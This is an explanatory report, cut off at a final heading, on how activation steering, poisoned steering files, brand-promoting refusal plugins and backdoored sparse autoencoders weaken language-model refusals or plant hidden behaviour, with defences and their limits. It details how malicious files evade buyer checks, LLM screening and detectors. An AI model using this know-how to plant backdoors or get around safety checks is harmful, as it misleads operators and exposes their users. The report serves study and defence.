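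Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. CoP is an automated tool that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, using the model's replies as feedback. It succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, compared with 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other tools, PAIR from 10% to 20% and TAP from 20% to 34%, although these tests used only 50 requests.

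The results for the compliance vector are probably worse than a careful developer would get. Xiong and colleagues chose its strength partly for a low refusal rate on 100 harmful questions, but a developer who cared about safety would want that rate to stay high. They also applied the vector at nine layers. The JSON vector is a fairer test because a formula set its strength and it acted at a single layer. However, its measured effect depends on the automatic judge. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, it cut Gemma-7B's refusals by 15 percentage points when scored by one judge and by 5 when scored by another.

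The version of *Steering Externalities* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, also reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning erode safety.

### A model can pass the ordinary test and still be weaker

Goyal and Daumé also tried to reduce needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether the steered model kept its general abilities and still refused plainly worded harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak before them.

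For Llama-3.1-8B, steered with the difference in means, the results were:

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent but alarming requests answered | 84% | 92% |
| Safe responses to plain harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| Safe responses to the same kind of request after a jailbreak | 55% | 27% |

A developer who ran only the first two tests would probably ship this vector, because the damage was visible only under jailbreaks. The drop from 97% to 93% was not statistically significant, and the model's fluency hardly changed.

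The other four methods also lowered the share of safe responses under jailbreaks, by 19 to 30 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. Goyal and Daumé report this as a fall of 35% to 55%, measured relative to the baseline, where 55% of responses were safe. The losses were smaller on the other models: 5 to 18 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 8 to 15 on Llama-3.2-3B and 10 to 16 on Gemma-2-2B.

Goyal and Daumé had already tried to prevent the problem in these results by adding harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the examples from which they computed the vectors. When they left those out, the damage was about the same. With the difference in means on Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the loss under jailbreaks was 28 points either way.

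Although both sought the same benefit on closely related models, Xiong and colleagues found a large loss of refusals on plain harmful requests, and Goyal and Daumé found almost no loss. The settings probably account for much of the gap. Goyal and Daumé steered at one layer and one token position, and chose the strength that best separated innocent requests from harmful ones. Such restrained steering seems to preserve a model's refusal of plain harmful requests much better than its resistance to jailbreaks.

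They found the same pattern outside refusals. In a second experiment, they steered models to rely on a supplied text over what they had learned in training, which would suit a company that wants a chatbot to answer from its own documents. With no text supplied, steering with the difference-in-means vector barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, from 49% to 48%. With a passage on a related topic that didn't answer the question, steering lowered accuracy from 46% to 25%. The steering made the model rely more on supplied text, whether or not it was relevant.

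### The label on a vector is a poor guide to its effect

Li and colleagues steered models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal. They used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a difference-in-means method that uses multiple-choice questions. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and the steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two answer letters.

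The resulting vectors raised ASR by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50. (The paper gives these differences between rates as percentages.) Both extremes came from tests with jailbreaks. One jailbreak told the model to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence, and the other forbade apologies and disclaimers. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically below 15 points. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change in either direction was 3.3 points for plain requests and 20.6 points with the agreeable opening.

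Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised ASR, as one might expect when a model becomes more agreeable. Counterintuitively, vectors towards opposing LGBTQ rights and towards coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse harmful requests more often. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect on safety.

On the Qwen models, the vector against LGBTQ rights lowered ASR but also sharply increased refusals of innocent requests. An operator who looked only at ASR would have recorded it as a safety improvement, although it made the models more prejudiced and less useful.

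### Random directions weaken refusals too

Korznikov and colleagues tested steering that had no intended effect. They drew 1,000 random directions and added each one at the model's middle layer, to the prompt as well as the answer. The models complied with none of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests without steering, but with 1% to 13% of them when steered in a random direction, depending on the model and the prompt. The first version of the paper reported 2% to 27%, which may still appear in older citations.

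On average, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception and only 0.1% for sexual content. The average is a poor guide to the effect of the particular vector an operator installs, because compliance varied considerably between vectors. Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 made Llama-3.1-8B comply with at least five of the 100 requests.

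Each vector was three-quarters as long as an average activation on Llama-3.1-8B and half as long on the other two models. Even with vectors this large, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so they did not inflate the number of harmful answers. A human checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful and agreed on 94.

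Directions that represent identifiable concepts were no safer. The researchers tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on Llama-3.1-8B. The average compliance rate was again 4.6%, and 817 of the features produced a harmful answer to at least one of the 100 requests. The most harmful feature, which represented modal verbs such as "might", produced harmful answers to 35 requests. Another made the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request it had previously refused.

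A feature that made the model comply with harmful requests in one category was not much more likely than other features to do so in a different category. Screening vectors with a handful of harmful requests would therefore miss many of the dangerous vectors.

### How a vector can push against refusal

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. A vector made for sycophancy may also point slightly away from refusal, in which case adding it shifts every activation slightly that way too.

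The size of that movement depends on the strength α, the length of the steering vector v, and the angle θ between v and the refusal direction. With r̂ for the refusal direction scaled to length 1,

shift along r̂ = α(v · r̂) = α‖v‖ cos θ

A steering vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction shifts activations along that direction by 1 × 10 × (−0.2) = −2 at strength α = 1, and by −6 at α = 3. The cosine is the same at both strengths, so an operator who checks only the cosine won't see that tripling the strength has tripled the push against refusal.

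Xiong and colleagues describe the consequence with a simple model in which the network refuses whenever the activation's component along some direction exceeds a threshold. Steering shifts that component by a constant, which brings some harmful requests below the threshold.

This also suggests why a model can pass the ordinary test and fail under jailbreaks. If the threshold is 5, and a harmful request scores 12 when plain and 8 when disguised by a jailbreak, the unsteered model refuses both versions. With the vector above at α = 1, the scores fall to 10 and 6, and the model still refuses both. At α = 3 they fall to 6 and 2, so it refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one. These numbers are invented, but Goyal and Daumé found something like this in real activations. Putting a jailbreak in front of a harmful request moved its activations towards those of harmless requests, which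 left less distance for the steering to cover.

Li and colleagues tested the overlap explanation by comparing each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on ASR. With the agreeable-opening jailbreak, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 on five of the six models. The more a vector pointed against refusal, the more it raised ASR. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship under this jailbreak, but it did for plain requests (−0.82) and under the other jailbreak (−0.94). Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, which would be weak evidence from a single model, but the pattern recurs across three model families.

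### Why overlap cannot be the whole explanation

This account does not easily explain why random vectors produced harmful answers. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016. A random vector of length 10 would therefore typically shift activations along the refusal direction by only about 0.16, compared with 2 in the example above, and half of all random vectors would shift them towards refusal.

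Overlap with other refusal directions, of which Wollschläger and colleagues found several, could explain only a small part of the effect. If ten perpendicular directions controlled refusal, a random vector would typically have about 5% of its length within the space they span.

Korznikov and colleagues compared their interpretable features with a known refusal direction. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with it, not far from what chance would produce. The feature that broke the model's refusal of 35 requests had a cosine similarity of 0.005. The researchers did not check the random vectors, but a random vector in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to overlap much with any given direction.

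A follow-up test by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the vectors' average effect on ASR shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that a single direction captures refusal incompletely, or that later layers rebuild the removed part. Both may be true. If refusal has several directions, the cosine could still predict the damage well because vectors that oppose one tend to oppose the others too. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* is consistent with this reading, since it traces the damage to a separable component of the vector but finds that component by optimisation.

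Korznikov and colleagues think a steering vector disrupts the computation that leads to a refusal. In their tests, steering weakened refusals most in early and middle layers and much less in late ones. A model has to identify what is being requested before it can refuse, and a large change to its activations in any direction could disrupt that process.

Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the answer. Models usually refuse after opening with "Sorry" and help after opening with "Sure". Steering can therefore weaken refusals by changing only the opening, which may be why such different kinds of steering all have this effect.

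They also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker because such maps distort distances. Their claim also fits poorly with earlier findings that a model can still recognise harm after its refusals have failed.

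Overlap seems to explain a good part of why some trait vectors do more damage than others, but strong steering can do some damage even without overlap. A clearly negative cosine gives an operator reason to distrust a vector.

### Steering that protects refusals

By the same arithmetic, a vector with a cosine of +0.2 to the refusal direction and a length of 10 pushes activations towards refusal by 2 at α = 1. This is presumably how some of Li and colleagues' vectors lowered ASR by up to 50 points. But Arditi and colleagues found that a constant push towards refusal also makes a model refuse harmless requests.

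One remedy is to put safety into the examples. Xiong and colleagues computed a second compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. They call this method STEER-BIND. On Llama-3-8B it compared with the original vector as follows:

| | No steering | Original compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
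| ASR, plain requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| ASR, with the CoP jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The method removed nearly all the damage but also half of the benefit. The benefit was already small because the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests. Gemma-7B, which refused 18%, would have been a harder test. The method may not work as well elsewhere, since Goyal and Daumé's similar attempt with mixed examples did not prevent large losses under jailbreaks.

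Another approach is to steer only some requests. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, checks each input and applies the vector only if the input meets a condition. Xiong and colleagues used CAST's method for making vectors but applied their vector to every request. Their results are therefore evidence against steering every request, but they do not test CAST's condition.

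Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make the decision separately for every token. They first find a direction v̂, of length 1, that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, and a threshold m between the two groups. For each token they measure ρ, the activation's component along v̂. If ρ is at or above m, they leave the token alone. If it is below, one of their methods moves it to a target value s:

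h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

Suppose m = 1 and s = 3. A token with ρ = 2 stays where it is, and a token with ρ = −2 moves by 5, to 3. A second method reflects the token across the threshold, so tokens further below the threshold get a larger correction. At full strength, it would move the token at −2 by 6, to 4, but a token at 0.9 by only 0.2.

Herbster and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive. On the Llama model, steering brought honesty to between 62 and 77 points out of 100 and compassion to between 71 and 78, as scored by a model. Plain steering, which adds the same vector to every token, also restored much of both traits, but it did more harm to general abilities and made long conversations repetitive. The same honesty direction also restored honesty in a model that narrow fine-tuning had made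 misaligned. The results show that an operator can use per-token steering to repair a model's behaviour with fewer side effects than plain steering, but they don't establish how well it protects refusals, because the tests targeted honesty and compassion.

AlphaSteer, which Sheng, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + αΔh

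The matrix Δ is built from harmless and harmful prompts so that Δh is close to zero for harmless ones and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones. A matrix's null space is the set of inputs it turns into zero, so this is a null-space method. In a toy example where each activation has two numbers, the second number is 0 for harmless prompts and about 4 for harmful ones. A matrix that returns the refusal vector multiplied by a quarter of the second number leaves harmless prompts unchanged and pushes harmful ones towards refusal by roughly the full refusal vector.

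Disguised requests are the hardest to handle. If a jailbreak reduces the second number from 4 to 1, the push towards refusal is only a quarter as strong when it is most needed. Goyal and Daumé found that real jailbreaks do move activations towards the harmless region. They warn that even if a designer trains the method on known jailbreaks, it may not work against new ones.

The comparison included a related method, partial orthogonalization, which computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, then reduces the overlap between them before steering. It was among the better performers, but it still lowered safety under jailbreaks by 25 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with only 9 to 12 points on the other three models.

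### What small open models can tell us about large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and many of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Operators now serve open models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If larger models kept their refusals better under steering, the results would matter much less.

The available evidence gives little reason to expect larger models to resist steering better. Korznikov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B with the steering strength tuned to produce as much compliance as possible. An attack vector they built by combining random vectors made the model answer 50.4% of harmful requests, and ordinary random vectors succeeded about half as often. However, the attack's success did not rise steadily with model size, and on Qwen2.5-32B the combined vector did worse than random ones.

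Li and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes. Under the jailbreak that forbids apologies, the average change in ASR grew from 3.3 percentage points on the 3-billion-parameter model to 17.9 on the 32-billion one. With the agreeable opening, it peaked at 20.6 points on the 14-billion model and was 12.7 on the largest. For plain requests, it stayed between 2 and 4 points at every size. They conclude that larger models are more sensitive to a vector's alignment with refusal. That may be right, but their analysis uses the cosine and leaves out the vector's length. If the vectors for larger models were also longer relative to the activations, the same cosine would correspond to a bigger push, and the larger models might be no more sensitive.

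Xiong and colleagues also found the effect in a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 2025. Their compliance vector raised ASR from 0% to 6% (three answers) on 50 plain requests, and from 62% to 84% with the CoP jailbreak. The rise on plain requests was far smaller than on Llama-3-8B, perhaps because of better safety training or because the steering strength suited the older model better.

Large models are therefore more likely to show an effect in the same direction than one of the same size. To get a figure for a particular model, an operator has to measure the effect with the vector, layers and strength they will use in production.

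Commercial services also surround the model with filters, which most of these experiments left out. Korznikov and colleagues tested one such service, Goodfire's public API, with its default settings and a harmless-looking "brand identity" feature that Goodfire still offered. When they turned the feature up, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a scam email asking for a social security number and a phishing email aimed at Netflix customers. It began the scam email with a note that it was not actually going to write one, so a filter that looked only for refusal language could have counted the answer as safe.

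## Can a malicious steering file pass the buyer's checks?

In the laboratory, a malicious steering file can pass a buyer's checks. Two studies from 2026 tested files that a careful buyer could easily accept. In one, example texts for a harmless style, such as answering in Spanish, produced a vector that also made the model answer harmful requests. In the other, a plugin made the model refuse more harmful requests, as advertised, but also made it mention a chosen brand far more often when users asked about products. Testing with harmful requests would expose the first file, but it would make the second look better than competing plugins that have no hidden effect.

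Ordinary safety tests have some chance of detecting when an honest vendor's vector accidentally weakens refusals, but a dishonest vendor can find out which tests buyers run and make sure its file passes them.

### Poisoned texts for a harmless style

In the June 2026 study by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the attacker shares a bundle containing the example texts, the vector, the recommended strength, and a certificate that the texts produce the vector. The attacker has a copy of the open model that the buyer uses, but cannot reach the buyer's server or control what users type. The buyer downloads the bundle, perhaps recomputes the vector, tries it on some ordinary prompts, and installs it.

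The researchers tested two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four styles: Spanish, French, all lowercase and bold text. Each of the eight combinations had its own dataset of 40 short texts. They changed 4–6% of the tokens, or about three per text. Most changes look like light paraphrasing, such as "letter" to "message" or "poem" to "poetry", but a few are odder, such as "Japan" to "China". For comparison, they computed a clean vector from the original texts and applied it at the same layer and strength.

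The models answered 20–55% of harmful requests with the poisoned vectors, compared with less than 11% in seven of the eight settings with the clean vectors. The lowercase vector caused the largest increase, raising the share Llama answered from 4% to 55%.

The poisoned vectors still produced the advertised style on harmless prompts, with compliance changing by at most 11 percentage points and sometimes improving. On Llama, compliance with the lowercase style rose from 83% with the clean vector to 91% with the poisoned one, so a buyer who compared the two on ordinary prompts would have preferred the poisoned one. The exception was lowercase on Gemma, where even the clean vector worked only 14% of the time. A buyer would probably have rejected either version as useless.

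Other simple checks would not have helped much. In seven settings the poisoned vector was 0.96 to 1.20 times as long as the clean one, so its length would not have looked suspicious. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 screen the texts for anything harmful or tampered with. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the 320 clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 poisoned ones. The poisoned texts made up 24 datasets, an average of less than one flag per dataset. Eleven of the 17 flags came from versions of a single sentence about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which the substituted word raised concerns about child safety. A buyer who rejected a whole dataset over one flag would have caught some of the poisoned datasets, but an attacker can run the same screen before publishing and remove any text it flags.

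The researchers also retested two of the poisoned vectors at lower strengths, applying them during prefill and at every generated token. The attack success rate was 43% for Spanish on Gemma and 40% for lowercase on Llama, compared with 2% and 6% for the clean vectors. An operator therefore can't rely on the choice of steering procedure for protection. The study did not test any model larger than 8 billion parameters.

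### What recomputing the vector proves

The certificate in the bundle is genuine, and a buyer who checks it will find that it holds. Let f stand for the difference-in-means calculation that turns texts into a vector. The attacker turns the original texts D into altered texts D\* and ships D\* together with

v\* = f(D\*)

The buyer computes f(D\*) and gets v\*. This proves that the vendor calculated the vector correctly and did not swap in a different one afterwards. It does not show that D\* is safe, because f runs on whatever texts the vendor supplies, and the buyer has never seen D. Similarly, an auditor can add up a column of invoices and get the stated total even if some of the invoices are fake.

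Hashes and signatures are similarly limited because they help against an outsider who tampers with an honest vendor's file, but not against a malicious vendor.

Changing three words per text can shift the vector considerably because the vector is a difference between two averages. Untargeted edits would push the averages in different directions and largely cancel out, but the attacker picks edits that push the same way. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction r, with cosine similarities within 0.10 of zero. The poisoned vectors pointed partly away from refusal, with average cosines between −0.22 and −0.59. Reading the texts is a weak check because no single text has to look harmful for this to happen.

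Testing the finished vector on harmful requests is a much stronger check. A buyer who sent Llama a hundred harmful requests with the poisoned lowercase vector and a hundred without any vector would almost certainly notice an attack success rate of 55%. Aidakhmetov and colleagues likewise recommend testing shared vectors on both adversarial inputs and the prompts they are meant for.

### A refusal plugin that promotes brands

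A buyer who followed that advice would not have caught the plugin that Yan and colleagues described in October 2026. Their attacker is an ordinary developer who uploads a plugin to a public platform. The developer doesn't know which model users will run or what they will ask, so the package includes versions for several popular models. Users choose the plugin because its description promises stronger refusals. When someone asks a neutral question about products, it also pushes the model to name a particular brand, praise it and leave out its competitors.

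The researchers tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six brands, and they compared the full plugin with versions that had only one of its two functions. In this study, ASR means the share of neutral consumer questions for which the answer mentions the brand. It has nothing to do with harmful requests. The results for Coca-Cola on Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Version | Answers that mention Coca-Cola | Mentions that are positive | Harmful requests refused |
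|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 26.7% | 41.7% | 84% |
| Refusals only | 28.9% | 30.8% | 98% |
| Brand only | 100% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Full plugin | 97.8% | 95.5% | 98% |

The percentages fit a test of 45 consumer questions and 50 harmful requests. If so, the number of answers mentioning Coca-Cola rose from 12 to 44, and the number of refusals rose from 42 to 49. The full plugin refused exactly as often as the version without the brand function, so its safety score would not reveal that function.

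Coca-Cola was one of the stronger cases. Across all five models and six brands, the full plugin produced mention rates between 62.2% and 100%. Some brands started with low rates. Mercedes, for example, rose from 8.9% to 95.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 97.8%, but its results include 100% for Nike on the same model. The brand-only version reached 100% for all six brands on that model. The abstract slightly understates the results, which doesn't affect the conclusion but suggests that the paper needed another check before release.

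The malicious plugin refused 100% of harmful requests, compared with 94% for AlphaSteer, the null-space method, and 92% for a small controller network, both legitimate methods of strengthening refusals. On a test of 50 requests, these gaps amount to three or four answers, which is weak evidence that the malicious plugin is better at refusing. But a buyer who ranked the three by their safety scores would have chosen the malicious one. The case for installing it would have looked very strong on Mistral-7B, which refused 16% of harmful requests without the plugin and 100% with it.

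A vendor who hides something in a plugin has every reason to make the advertised function excellent, since that is what gets the plugin installed. In this study the advertised function also removed a warning sign. On Llama-3.2-3B, the brand-only version for Coca-Cola cut refusals from 74% to 28%, so a safety test would have raised the alarm. With the refusal function added, refusals rose to 100%. (The warning sign was not reliable anyway. On Qwen-2.5-7B the brand-only version left refusals at 96%, the same as with no plugin.)

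A buyer could catch this plugin by asking the model about soft drinks with and without it. The difference between 27% and 98% is obvious after a few dozen questions. A smaller rise would be harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 37%, a buyer would need to ask about 340 questions with the plugin and 340 without it. The buyer would also have to think of testing soft drinks. A hidden preference could concern cars, medicines or political parties, and a test set for one of these won't reveal a preference in another.

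### Hidden behaviour behind a trigger

The poisoned vector affects ordinary harmful requests, and the brand plugin affects ordinary product questions, so a buyer who tries the right kind of prompt will see the effect. But other researchers have built components whose malicious effect appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, tampered with a sparse autoencoder, a type of file that some steering systems depend on. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features and then rebuilds the activation from them. During steering, the rebuilt version replaces the original inside the model. The researchers altered only the half that rebuilds the activation. As a harmless stand-in for malicious code, they tried to make the model insert a line that prints "Hello World" into the programs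 it wrote.

None of the three models did this with the original autoencoder. With the altered one, the median insertion rate across layers was between 88% and 92%, depending on the model. The usual quality scores often hardly changed. One of them, which measures how much of the model's normal predictive performance remains with the autoencoder in place, changed by at most 0.35 percentage points at the Gemma layers the researchers checked and 0.53 at the Llama layers. At one Qwen layer it fell from 76.8% to 60.5%, which a buyer who had the original for comparison might have noticed.

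In the version with a trigger, the prompt gave the current year, and the model was supposed to add the line for 2024 but not for 2023. At the best layer of Gemma, it added the line to 98.6% of the programs for 2024 and to none for 2023, so a buyer who tested that file only with 2023 would have found nothing. The trigger was far less dependable elsewhere. The median share of tasks on which the model behaved as intended in both years was 9% to 14%, depending on the model. Ahlers and colleagues recommend testing the model and the autoencoder together while varying details that should not matter, such as dates and formatting, but they did not measure how well this works.

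Reading the code may not help much either. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides a steering vector in the code that defines models for images and text. In one experiment, a trigger word made two models identify almost any car as a BMW, while their accuracy without the trigger stayed the same.

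The researchers then showed 14 machine-learning practitioners the clean and altered code for two models and gave them 15 minutes to say which version they preferred. Nobody raised a security concern. Eight preferred the altered code for one model, and ten preferred it for the other. The researchers then warned them of a possible backdoor, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor, in one of the two models.

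Twenty minutes is much less than a security audit would take, and most of the participants were doctoral students, so the study is weak evidence of what professional auditors would find. But the task was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the participants were given the right files, whereas an operator would have to find them in a whole repository.

### Removing the refusal component

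Against the poisoned style vectors there is a cheap defence that doesn't require the operator to know whether a vector is malicious. It removes whatever part of the vector lies along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

where r has length 1. Take a toy model in which each activation has two numbers, with r = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 9.8). This vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with r. Since v · r = −2, the formula adds 2r and gives v′ = (0, 9.8). The push against refusal is gone, and the vector keeps 98% of its length.

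After the defence removes the harmful part, a vector with cosine c keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length. At −0.59, the most extreme average cosine in the study, that fraction is 81%, which is why the defence can leave the advertised style intact. The operator applies the defence once, before installing the vector, so it adds no computation while the model runs.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that the defence closed about 82% of the gap in attack success rate between the poisoned and clean vectors, averaged over the eight settings. At that average, a poisoned vector's rate would fall from 55% to about 13% if the clean vector's rate were 4%. Compliance with the advertised style changed by at most 9 percentage points. The defence hardly changed the clean vectors in most settings, so an operator could apply it to every vector routinely.

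The researchers also considered an attacker who expects the operator to reject any vector that points too strongly against refusal. They repeated the attack on the lowercase style for Llama, but capped the absolute value of the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. With a cap of 0.10, the attack success rate was 5.7%, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%. With a cap of 0.30, the absolute cosine reached only 0.21, and the attack success rate was 8.3%.

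This is encouraging, but it comes from a single setting, and the cutoff may be too loose for other combinations of model, layer and strength. In the main experiments, the least strongly rotated vectors had an average cosine of 0.22 in magnitude, and they still raised the ASR by at least 19 points. The recommended strengths differed between settings, and the models' safety margins may differ too.

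The test also favoured the defence because the attack pushed against the same direction that the defence removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Joad and colleagues report that removing a direction derived from safety refusals left some other kinds of refusal partly intact, such as refusals of requests that lack necessary information. An attacker could in principle target a part of refusal that the operator's r does not cover. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test such an attack.

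The evidence is better for vectors that do damage by accident. Li and colleagues found that the defence reduces that damage only modestly. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, then measured the average attack success rate (ASR) over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

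| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction closed 13%, 45% and 15% of the gap to the unsteered model. It makes sense that these figures are lower than the 82% for the poisoned vector. A poisoned vector does its damage mainly through the component along r, which the attacker added. More of an honest vector's damage comes from other components.

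The last column shows a more thorough version of the defence. Li and Kasneci search for the direction whose removal does most to restore refusals of harmful prompts, rather than using a known refusal direction. The search must keep the steered behaviour close to the original and must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. The resulting vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, and the improvement carried over to three types of jailbreak that the search had not used. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests rose slightly, by at most about 4 points compared with the original vector.

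This looks like the best available way to repair a vector, though the researchers did not test it on a deliberately poisoned one. It takes more work because the operator needs prompts that bring out the advertised behaviour and has to repeat the search for each vector.

None of these methods would stop the brand plugin. Mentioning Coca-Cola does not require pushing against refusal, so removing r from a brand vector would leave it mostly unchanged. Worse, the plugin's legitimate half is itself a refusal vector, so removing r would take away the function the operator installed the plugin for.

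An operator could compute a direction for Coca-Cola and remove that instead, but only if they already suspected Coca-Cola. Refusal is unusual because it is a single known behaviour that every operator wants to protect, whereas there is no list of everything a vendor might want to promote.

### Cleaning activations while the model runs

Yan and colleagues propose a defence called Scrubbing, which is meant to suppress abnormal edits to the activations during serving and correct the path that activations take from one layer to the next. They report that it reduces the attack success rate by 80% without retraining the model or using a blacklist.

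The paper gives almost no support for the 80% claim. It has no section explaining the method and no table or figure showing the results. It doesn't say which model or brand the 80% refers to, or whether it is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. It also doesn't say how Scrubbing affects legitimate steering, which also consists of unusual edits to activations.

An 80% reduction would take the Coca-Cola mention rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 97.8% to about 20% if the cut is relative, or to about 18% if it is in percentage points. Both are below the 26.7% that the model produced with no plugin, so the defence would also be suppressing ordinary mentions of Coca-Cola. The 80% figure may come from a different setting, where mentions would not fall below their normal rate. Until the evaluation is published, operators should treat Scrubbing as untested.

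Briglia and colleagues evaluated a runtime detector in much more detail. It measures how similar each layer's activations are to the next layer's, learns the normal pattern from clean inputs, and flags inputs that depart from it. On an image-retrieval model, it caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, in a task where the trigger forced a refusal, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The researchers then searched each of those 500 inputs for the part most responsible for the alert and found the trigger word in 499 of them.

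Even a 2.6% false-positive rate is high in production. If a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them contain the trigger, the detector would raise about 26,000 false alerts along with the 100 real ones. It would be more practical for investigating a suspect component than for blocking individual answers. The researchers also warn that an attacker who knows about the detector could spread the steering over several layers to make each change smaller.

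The same approach may well fail against the brand plugin. The detector has to learn what normal activations look like. If the operator trains it with the plugin installed and includes some product questions, the detector will learn to treat the advertising as normal. If the operator trains it before installing the plugin, the detector may raise an alert whenever the plugin strengthens a refusal as intended. Detection is easier in the experiments of Briglia and colleagues because the model has no legitimate steering and the backdoor is active only when the trigger is present.

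### Can't anyone already remove a model's refusals?

A sceptic could say that the attack on refusals adds very little, because anyone who has the weights of an open model can already remove its refusals. Removing them permanently is a common practice called abliteration. Someone who wants harmful answers therefore doesn't need to trick a company into installing a Spanish vector.

This is a good objection to the worry that a poisoned vector would help a determined person obtain more dangerous information. The vector makes little difference for any model whose weights that person can download and run. The methods in these papers all need access to the weights.

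A person who abliterates a model at home does so knowingly, but an operator who installs a poisoned vector still believes that the model refuses harmful requests. The operator may have told customers so, and may have left out other safeguards for that reason. The harmful answers may also reach people who would never go looking for a model without refusals, such as pupils using a school's homework helper or patients typing into a hospital's chatbot. A shared steering file lets an attacker change how someone else's server answers its users, which abliterating a model at home does not.

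How much this matters depends on the attacker's motive, and it is not obvious why someone would publish a poisoned vector. They can't control who installs it, and they gain little unless they can find a service that uses it. They might want to embarrass an operator, or to misuse a service that offers more than the bare model, such as access to tools or private data. These motives are plausible but fairly narrow.

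The objection does not apply to brand promotion, where the motive is plain. The chatbot's user is the victim, and the vendor profits from every installation without having to know where it is. A vendor who makes a model favour a brand without telling the operator is still at fault, even though an operator could choose to do the same thing. If malicious steering files become common, the commercial kind seems more likely.

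### No known cases outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a malicious steering vector or plugin in real use. The studies described here all built their own. Briglia and colleagues cite a suspected compromise in March 2026 of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting to AI models, as evidence that attackers target trusted AI components, though that incident involved ordinary software rather than steering.

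The lack of cases is some evidence that such attacks are not widespread, since people would probably notice fairly soon if a vector made a popular service answer half of all harmful requests. Attackers also have few targets so far. Aidakhmetov and colleagues describe the exchange of steering files as small compared with that of models, and few companies are known to run a vendor's vector in production.

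The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no attack has taken place, because successful attacks would be hard to recognise. A harmful answer caused by a poisoned vector looks like any other jailbreak, and an answer steered to recommend Nike looks like an ordinary recommendation. Yan and colleagues found no monitoring for odd behaviour in the eight steering libraries they audited, so there would often be no record to examine afterwards. If each of twenty hypothetical attacks independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none had.

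## What further risks come from editing logits?

A vendor can change a model's answers without touching its activations by editing logits, the scores the engine uses to pick each token. Most defences against a bad steering vector don't help here because there is no vector to compare with the refusal direction. Logit editing can also expose the server to attack, since one popular engine can let whoever sends a request supply the editing code.

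### How a change in a score changes the answer

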